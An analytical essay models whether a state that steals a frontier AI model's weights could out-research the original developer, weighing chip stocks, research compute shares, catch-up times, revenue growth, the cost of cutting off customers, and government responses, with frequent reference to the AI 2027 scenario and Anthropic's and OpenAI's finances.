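These calculations treat human researchers as part of the effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which AI progress speeds up research. Better algorithms let each chip do more research work, and more capable models reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so the ones left to people limit overall progress. A thief gains both kinds of progress with the weights, but it needs its own staff for the remaining tasks. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it can't show whether those or the tasks left to people would limit research first.

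#### What a thief's mix of chips would do

China's chips are equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s for running models, but only about 1.2 million for large training runs. If researchers' labour can replace experiments, the thief can use the chips that suit running models for automated researchers and lose little. If it can't, the thief will have plenty of automated researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

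In the worst case for the thief, only chips suited to large training runs count, and it has about 0.69 times OpenAI's compute. If the thief uses 90% of its compute for research and OpenAI uses 66%, the thief has 0.94 times OpenAI's research compute and no longer leads. This case is too pessimistic, because much research doesn't need large training runs.

### The head start

The developer keeps working while the thief installs the model and gathers chips, so the thief starts some way behind.

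Suppose the developer is L months ahead and the thief's research is r times as fast. Each month the developer adds one month of progress and the thief adds r months' worth, so the gap shrinks by r − 1 months. It closes after

L ÷ (r − 1) months.

A three-month lag takes 15 months to close at a relative speed of 1.2 and 7.5 months at 1.4. At 1 the lag stays the same, and below 1 it grows.

The formula holds even if progress is accelerating, as long as neither side's research compute changes. The thief passes through the same stages as the developer did, r times as fast. But r compares their speeds at the same stage of technology. Until the thief catches up, the developer has the better model, so it may be progressing faster than the thief for most of the race.

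The table shows the number of months needed to close a three-month lag, for three values of λ.

| Thief's research compute, relative to the developer's | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (0.92 times the chips, 90% against 66%) | 43 | 21 | 12 |
| 1.36 (equal chips, 90% against 66%) | 31 | 15 | 8 |
| 1.8 (equal chips, 90% against 50%) | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 2.05 (1.5 times the chips, 90% against 66%) | 12 | 6 | 3 |

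The three-month lag is an assumption. It would be shorter if the thief took a model still in internal testing, and longer if the model was already on sale. The thief would also need time to rebuild any training code and data it had failed to steal. If its research ran 1.2 times as fast as the developer's, each extra month of lag would add five months to the catch-up time.

Most of the times in the table, which are given in months, understate how far the thief could fall behind in ability. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a company whose experiment compute stays fixed while its AI labour grows in proportion to the quality of its software. If the returns to software research are high enough, progress keeps speeding up. A fixed lag in months then becomes a widening gap in ability, and a thief that would draw level after 15 months might be dangerously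 far behind in the tenth.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known detailed account of such a race is the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the thief doesn't overtake. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its leading developer, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American company, OpenBrain. The state starts to merge the country's AI projects, and the merged project soon has almost half of China's compute and builds a giant data centre. A summary on *AI 2027*'s website compares this data centre with a single top American lab, which would put the two sides about level.

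AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China steals Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, in February 2027. By March OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3, which it keeps to itself. By August DeepCent uses nearly all of China's compute, but that is now only 10% of the world's total, half of OpenBrain's share. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and progresses at half the pace. AI makes DeepCent's algorithmic research 10 times as fast as it would be without AI, and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast.

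Dean's compute forecast for the scenario gives OpenBrain a research share of 79% in that quarter. If DeepCent uses 90% of its compute for research, the break-even ratio is 0.88. Its actual ratio is 0.5, so it has 57% of OpenBrain's research compute. Dean also gives China a somewhat larger share of world compute by the end of 2027, 13%, which would raise DeepCent's research compute to about 70% of OpenBrain's in the last quarter.

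DeepCent would not have led even against a company that split its chips equally between customers and research, as OpenAI may have done in 2025. With half of OpenBrain's chips, DeepCent would lead only if OpenBrain used less than 45% of its own chips for research.

The scenario attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its shortage of compute, but compute explains only part of it if returns diminish. With λ at 0.6, 57% of the research compute gives 71% of the speed. For it to give only half the speed, λ would have to be about 1.2, which means that doubling research compute would more than double the speed. The age of DeepCent's model probably accounts for some of the rest. OpenBrain had a 10-fold research speed-up in June, two months before DeepCent did.

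The theft still helps China a great deal. DeepCent's lag falls from about six months to two, though this is partly because a spy passes on Agent-3's design and the plans for its successor. The lag then looks more likely to grow than to shrink, as it must when the thief has less research compute than the developer.

The scenario assumes a strong compute bottleneck. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast, but its algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. By September its AI researchers do a year's work in a week, but progress speeds up only about 50-fold because experiments need chips. These are the forecasters' assumptions, so they can't count as evidence for a bottleneck, but they show that a developer with more chips can stay ahead even when chips limit what AI labour can do.

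### The case for overtaking

A state thief could plausibly overtake a developer that used much of its compute to serve customers. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's compute stock sells its automated researcher widely and keeps 50% of its compute for research. The middle estimate of China's stock is 0.92 times OpenAI's. If the state took over almost all of China's stock and used 90% for research, it would have 1.66 times the developer's research compute. With λ at 0.6, it would be 1.35 times as fast and would close a three-month lag in eight to nine months.

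Two findings suggest that the developer would not pull further ahead in the meantime. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, a better model adds little research speed unless the developer also has more chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each step in capability adds too little for AI to accelerate its own progress. If the developer advances more slowly, the thief has more time to use its larger research budget.

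The thief can also choose which company to steal from. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and the middle estimate of China's stock was 1.3 times Anthropic's. If the thief used 90% of that stock for research and Anthropic used 66% of its own, the thief would have about 1.8 times Anthropic's research compute and would close a three-month lag in about seven months. It would then move ahead of Anthropic, but it would need longer to pass OpenAI if OpenAI's model were as good as Anthropic's and its research share as high.

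### The case against

To overtake, the thief needs nearly every chip in the country and a research share that no large developer with many customers has come near, and the developer must also keep no more than about two-thirds of its compute for research. DeepCent's ratio of 0.5 would be too low even then. The 0.92 estimate dates from the end of 2025, before any theft of an automated researcher could happen.

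The state also can't start with 90%. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent takes more than a year from the start of the merger to get the use of almost all of China's compute. The formula covers only the time after the thief reaches full speed, and until then the lag grows if the developer is doing more research.

A thief whose chips can't form large clusters may also gain less from each discovery. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements seem to help only in very large training runs. In the extreme case, a thief could find algorithms as good as the developer's and still have a weaker model, because it couldn't train one large enough to benefit. But researchers may have found large-scale improvements because they were looking for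 them, and a state with small clusters might find different ones.

The thief's most serious problem is how long it would take to catch up. With the middle stock of chips and 90% of its compute on research, against the developer's 66%, it would need about 21 months to close a three-month lag if λ is 0.6. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes nine months to go from an AI that can replace its best programmers to one far better than people at every mental task. The thief would still be behind at that point.

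The same forecasters think the events they describe for 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times more slowly. At that pace, nine months would become 45, longer than the 21 months the thief would need to catch up. But both sides would also have time to add chips, and the 21-month estimate is based on a constant ratio of 0.92 between their chip stocks.

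## What changes once a race is under way: revenue, new chips and cutting off customers

The catch-up times above assume that the thief's chip stock stays a fixed fraction of the developer's. In a real race both stocks grow, and the developer uses revenue from customers to rent many of its additional chips.

### How much compute customers pay for

Anthropic earned $0.40 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Sacra calculates that this fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. The higher price of short-term capacity could explain almost all of the fall. If the $5.0bn Anthropic spent on short-term capacity that quarter bought chips at one and a half times the long-contract price, getting the same chips under long contracts would have cut its compute bill from $9.86bn to about $8.2bn. It would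 then have earned $2.07 per dollar of compute.

Only part of that revenue can be spent on more chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That is about $10.8bn, or $4.50 for every dollar of compute that served paying customers. On average, the revenue from using a chip to serve customers for a month covered that chip's rent and left enough to rent a similar chip for four and a half months. A developer would first drop its least valuable customers, who bring in less than this.

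OpenAI's customers cover less of its costs. Its 2025 revenue was $13bn, while media reports put its cloud bill at $16bn, and investors made up the difference. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* (2026), from the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha, cites reports of internal projections that OpenAI's compute costs will reach $121bn in 2028 and that the company won't break even until 2029 or 2030.

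Investors are willing to fund AI developers partly because the developers have customers. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9bn a year, it announced $50bn of spending on infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50bn of debt financing through later disclosures, and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of the leading companies' compute. A year later Anthropic sold shares to the public and expected to receive about $79.4bn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A developer with no customers and no prospect of any would have struggled to raise either sum.

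### Two years of growth

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years. Epoch AI puts it at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Computing power grew faster, about 17-fold over the two years, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Forecasts for the next two years imply similar growth. According to UncoverAlpha, The Information reported that OpenAI had told investors it would have a mid-single-digit number of gigawatts at the end of 2026 and more than 10 in 2027. OpenAI also said Anthropic would go from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 7 or 8 at the end of 2027. OpenAI has reason to overstate its own growth to investors and understate a rival's, but even its figures for Anthropic imply that power supply will grow about 2.3-fold a year. If computing power per gigawatt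 also rises 25–40% a year, as OpenAI's did, Anthropic's compute will roughly triple each year.

Suppose a thief starts with 0.73 times the developer's compute, the break-even ratio, and puts 90% of it into research against the developer's 66%. The developer's compute triples every year and the thief's doubles.

| | Developer's total compute | Thief's total compute | Thief's fraction of the developer's | Developer's research compute | Thief's research compute |
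|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the theft | 100 | 73 | 0.73 | 66 | 66 |
| One year later | 300 | 147 | 0.49 | 198 | 132 |
| Two years later | 900 | 293 | 0.33 | 594 | 264 |

The thief starts with as much research compute as the developer, but after a year it has only two-thirds as much. It would still match the developer at that point if the share of the developer's compute going to research had fallen to 44%, and after two years if that share had fallen to 29%.

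The general rule is

ratio after t years = starting ratio × (thief's yearly growth ÷ developer's yearly growth)^t

Starting with more chips gives the thief little extra time. At these growth rates, a thief that started with 0.92 times the developer's stock, the middle estimate for China against OpenAI, would lose its lead in research compute in less than seven months. If λ, the exponent that sets how much extra effort speeds up research, is 0.6, it would make up only about a fifth of a three-month lag in that time, so it could overtake the developer only if it started less than three weeks behind.

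### If the growth rates differ

The result depends on the assumption that the thief grows more slowly than the developer. Each row below starts at a ratio of 0.73 and keeps the same research shares.

| Case | Developer's growth | Thief's growth | Ratio after one year | Ratio after two years | Thief's research compute after two years, relative to the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3× a year | 2× a year | 0.49 | 0.33 | 44% |
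| Developer grows as fast as OpenAI did | 4× a year | 2× a year | 0.37 | 0.18 | 25% |
| State matches the developer's growth | 3× a year | 3× a year | 0.73 | 0.73 | 100% |
| State outspends the developer | 3× a year | 4× a year | 0.98 | 1.30 | 178% |
| Developer's revenue stalls | 3×, then 1.5× | 2× a year | 0.49 | 0.65 | 89% |

#### A state that needs no revenue

A state can buy chips with tax money, so it doesn't need its research chips to earn revenue. The cost would be large but not impossible. Anthropic has contracts to pay $69.8bn for compute in the 12 months after September 2026. A fleet 73% as large would cost about $82bn over the same period at the 60% premium that the AI Futures Project thinks Chinese companies pay, so the thief would have to spend more than its victim for fewer chips.

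The thief may be limited by chips rather than money, though. China's supply of advanced chips depends on American export rules and on how many its own factories can make. Even buying the three million H200s considered earlier would give it only 2.5-fold growth in compute, less than a developer achieves in an ordinary year. To reach the fourth row, a state would need far more chips than its own industry produces, and the purchase would have to continue for two years without the United States stopping it.

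Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A state that began ordering chips on the day of the theft might face a similar wait, so the chips it had in the first year would depend mostly on decisions it made before the theft.

#### A developer whose revenue stalls

Contracts also protect a developer from a fall in demand for a while. The $69.8bn due in the year to September 2027 is 3.3 times what Anthropic spent on compute in the year before, using Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025. Payments due are not quite the same as recorded expenses, but the comparison suggests that Anthropic's compute could triple in that year even if its revenue stopped growing now.

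The growth would slow later. Another $378bn is due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $116bn a year, or 1.7 times the first year's amount. If the developer signed no new contracts and its compute grew 1.5-fold a year from the second year on, a thief whose compute doubled each year would return to the break-even ratio after about two years and five months. The thief would have done less research than the developer in that time, so it would have further to catch up.

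Growth shows early signs of slowing. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter after growing 144% in the second. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), attributes the slowdown partly to customers preferring rivals' models and expects growth to pick up again. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may be nearing saturation. The article says Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for what it has ordered.

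### Can a developer move its chips?

The growth figures are for a developer that carries on as before. It could instead move chips from serving customers to research, which would immediately shrink the allocation gap. Its gain would depend on how much compute it uses to serve customers. The table assumes the thief uses 90% of its compute for research.

| Developer's research share before the move | Break-even ratio before | After moving half the serving chips | After moving all of them | Gain in research compute from moving all |
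|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 2-fold |
| 66% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.5-fold |
| 80% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.25-fold |

The developers that serve the most customers look the most vulnerable to a thief, but they can also gain the most by cutting those customers off. With λ at 0.6, a developer that raised the share of its compute spent on research from 66% to 100% would do research about 1.3 times as fast.

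The S-1 describes compute as one shared resource, which implies that the chips serving customers are not kept separate from those used for research. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds that the company has built software to assign work to different kinds of chip across several cloud providers. A company with such software can probably reassign chips quickly.

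Developers have moved chips at short notice before, though mostly towards customers. In March 2025 a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour, according to the newsletter UncoverAlpha. The newsletter quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company was "forced to do a lot of unnatural things", including borrowing compute from its research division and delaying new features. This second-hand account doesn't give the number of chips moved, but it suggests that a developer can shift compute between research and customers within days, and that OpenAI put its new users first when the two competed.

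Anthropic did something closer to the opposite in early 2026, keeping many chips for research while customers ran into usage limits much sooner than before. Some users of its coding tool reported that an allowance meant to last five hours ran out in less than 90 minutes. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending in those months, so Anthropic could have given them more chips. Revenue still more than doubled in the next quarter. UncoverAlpha calls this situation the "inference trap", in which the company with the best model attracts so many users that it must limit them, raise prices or take compute from training.

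A developer can more easily withhold chips from new demand than take them from existing customers. The nearest example of taking them away is Anthropic's decision to offer Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, to only about 50 organisations, though customers lost nothing they already had. Anthropic gave cybersecurity as its reason, and UncoverAlpha suspects that a shortage of compute was another, since Anthropic was already struggling to serve its older and cheaper model.

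OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026, described earlier, show that a developer can reassign large amounts of compute within a week, but most of those chips moved from one kind of research to another.

The chips that serve customers are not all equally useful for research. Some may be near users, in clusters too small for a large training run, though they could still run automated researchers, small experiments and much of reinforcement learning. Others may not belong to the developer. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and if those companies run Claude on their own chips, Anthropic can stop the sales but can't necessarily use the chips for research.

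### What it costs to cut customers off

A developer could cut off customers in stages, starting with free users, who bring in no direct revenue. At Anthropic they used at most 7% of compute in the first half of 2026. Small customers could be next. Sacra reports that about 40 million of them provided 26% of the company's revenue over the year to September 2026, while fewer than 12,000 large customers provided the rest. If Anthropic sells subscriptions at a discount, as UncoverAlpha believes, small customers use more than 26% of the compute that serves paying customers, so dropping them would reduce that compute use by a larger share than it would reduce revenue.

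Contracts would only briefly delay a developer that wanted to cut off its customers. At the end of September, Anthropic still had $13.8bn of contracted services to deliver, less than its revenue in the third quarter alone. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that most customers are also free to leave, since many contracts let them reduce or stop their use with little or no notice. Many companies already buy from more than one developer and switch between them. A customer that Anthropic cut off could move to OpenAI the same day, and might not come back.

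The compute bill, however, would hardly fall, because much of it is payable whatever happens. Anthropic's contracts and leases total $895.4bn, and National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes a further $150bn to $175bn of possible payments outside that total. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). In an earlier draft of the prospectus, about 80% of the $518bn then committed was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

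During a race, a developer's commitments to pay for computing capacity put its finances at risk, but they also mean that chips keep arriving. If customers left, or the developer cut them off, it would still be paying for the capacity and could use all of it for research until the money ran out.

#### How long the money would last

Anthropic had $146.6bn of liquidity at the end of September, made up of $95.6bn in cash, $36.3bn in short-term investments and $14.8bn of unused credit. The share sale would raise that to about $226bn, or 23 times its compute expense in the third quarter. At that rate of spending the money would last almost six years, but its compute bill is about to rise steeply.

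- *First year.* The contracts require $69.8bn. Staff, partner fees and everything else cost about $5.7bn in the third quarter, leaving out a one-off $2.0bn charge for matching donations, so they would add about $23bn over a year. That leaves roughly $134bn.
- *Second year.* Compute at the later average of $116bn, plus the same other costs, comes to about $139bn, slightly more than what is left.

So Anthropic could do without any revenue for a little under two years. This estimate is crude. The money might last longer, because Anthropic would no longer pay partner fees and some staff pay is in shares. But lenders might withdraw the unused credit, and a company that had just given up $68bn a year of revenue would find it hard to raise more money.

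If revenue merely stayed at the third quarter's level, the same money would last into 2030.

#### When it would pay

Cutting off customers gives a developer more research compute now and less later. In the table, the developer starts with 100 units, 66 of them in research. If it keeps its customers, its compute triples each year. If it drops them, its compute still triples in the first year under contracts it has already signed, but grows only 1.5-fold in the second because it can't afford new ones.

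| | Research compute if it keeps customers | Research compute if it drops them | Thief's research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the theft | 66 | 100 | 66 |
| One year later | 198 | 300 | 132 |
| Two years later | 594 | 450 | 264 |

The developer that drops its customers does more research for about 19 months and less after that. Dropping them would help a developer that expected the race in AI research to be decided within a year, but hurt one that expected it to last three or four years. In this example the developer would not need to drop its customers, because its growth alone keeps it ahead of the thief. The case for dropping customers is strongest when the thief has a large stock of chips on the day of the theft, since new chips for either side would take a year or more to arrive.

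A developer can also use customers' money to rent chips at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. An average dollar of serving compute leaves $4.50 over. Even at twice the contract price, that would rent as many chips as $2.25 does under contract. Serving customers would then add more to research than taking the chips that serve them, as long as there were chips to rent, and in a race other developers would want those chips too.

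Suppliers can also take chips away. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, a rival developer, will cost it about $3.1bn a month at full delivery, so three months' payments would nearly equal its whole compute bill for the third quarter. After March 2027 at the latest, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Forlini reports that the S-1 lists a similar risk, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own need for compute first. Partly for that reason, Anthropic plans to lease its own data centres, and has agreed to pay $125.2bn in rent on them over five years.

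### What a government could do

The estimate of the thief's chips assumed that a state can take over nearly every AI chip in its country. The developer's government might do something similar. The United States has the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national-defence orders ahead of other work. It is an open legal question whether the act would let the government take chips from paying customers or give one company's chips to another. In *AI 2027*, officials consider using it to give trailing companies' data centres to the leading company.

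The comparison would be very different if the American companies pooled their compute. The five American developers that Epoch AI tracks were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's running chips amount to 1.6 million, or 26% of that. If a thief had all of China's chips and used 90% of them for research, it would match the pooled companies' research compute only if they kept less than 24% of their total for research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone would have 3.3 million, twice China's total.

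A government could also replace the revenue from customers, so that the developer could drop them without running out of money. Replacing all of Anthropic's revenue would cost about $68bn a year at the third-quarter rate. But governments, hospitals, banks and the armed forces use these models, and a government might want the company to keep serving them, which would limit how many chips could move to research.

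A theft might also slow the developer, because officials or the company's own managers could halt training until they had repaired the security failure. Anthropic set a partial precedent when it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports. After the share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment" of AI systems, taking as long as necessary to be confident that they are safe. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would bring further safety requirements.

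A pause by the developer could matter more than the difference in the share of compute each side puts into research. A thief with the middle stock of chips and 90% of them in research works about 1.14 times as fast as a developer with 66% in research, so it gains one month on the developer for every seven months of work. If the developer paused for a month, the thief would gain about a month in that time.

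### Whether the developer would notice in time

All of these responses require the developer to know that it is in a race. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a successful theft need not interrupt the company's work. In *AI 2027* the company notices the transfer almost at once and tells the White House. A careful thief might avoid detection, and it would have no reason to announce its success, since it has no product to sell. If it kept its new models to itself, outsiders would find its progress hard to see.

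A developer loses more by noticing a theft late if it has left more of its compute with customers. If the ratio of the chip stocks stays at 0.92, a developer with a research share of 66% loses a little under a month of its lead in six months. One with a share of 50% loses about two months, because the thief works 1.35 times as fast. The developer that would gain most from moving its chips therefore has the least time to find out that it needs to. Growth in its own stock gives it longer, because each month's new chips reduce the thief's advantage even if nobody knows about the theft.

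A developer may not need proof of a theft before it moves compute into research. Companies already watch each other closely, and one that saw any competitor catching up would have much the same reasons to make that move. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI, the core of its business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. A company that believes this will probably shift chips to research as its models get better at research, whether or not a theft has occurred.

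### When the gap is the developer's choice

The allocation gap exists because the developer chooses to serve customers, and the developer can change that choice only if it has another source of money. After its share sale, Anthropic can afford to do so for up to about two years, which is longer than the nine months that the last stage of the race takes in *AI 2027*. If such a company knew it was in a short race, it could choose to close the gap, and a thief relying on the gap could lose it within weeks.

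OpenAI looks less free to cut off its customers. Its revenue did not cover its compute bill in 2025, and investors who expect a growing business might stop funding a company that had turned its customers away. Unless it had large reserves or government support, it would have to keep serving them. The gap would then last as long as the race, but so would the growth that customers pay for, and each year that growth helps the developer more than the gap helps the thief.

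The thief has its best chance against a developer with neither growing revenue nor cash reserves. Suppose a developer's revenue stalls and it spends several years paying for chips it ordered when it expected to grow. Based on Anthropic's figures, it would use up its reserves by about 2030. It could not cut off its customers, because it would need their money every month, and it could not buy chips much faster than the state, because its revenue would not be growing.
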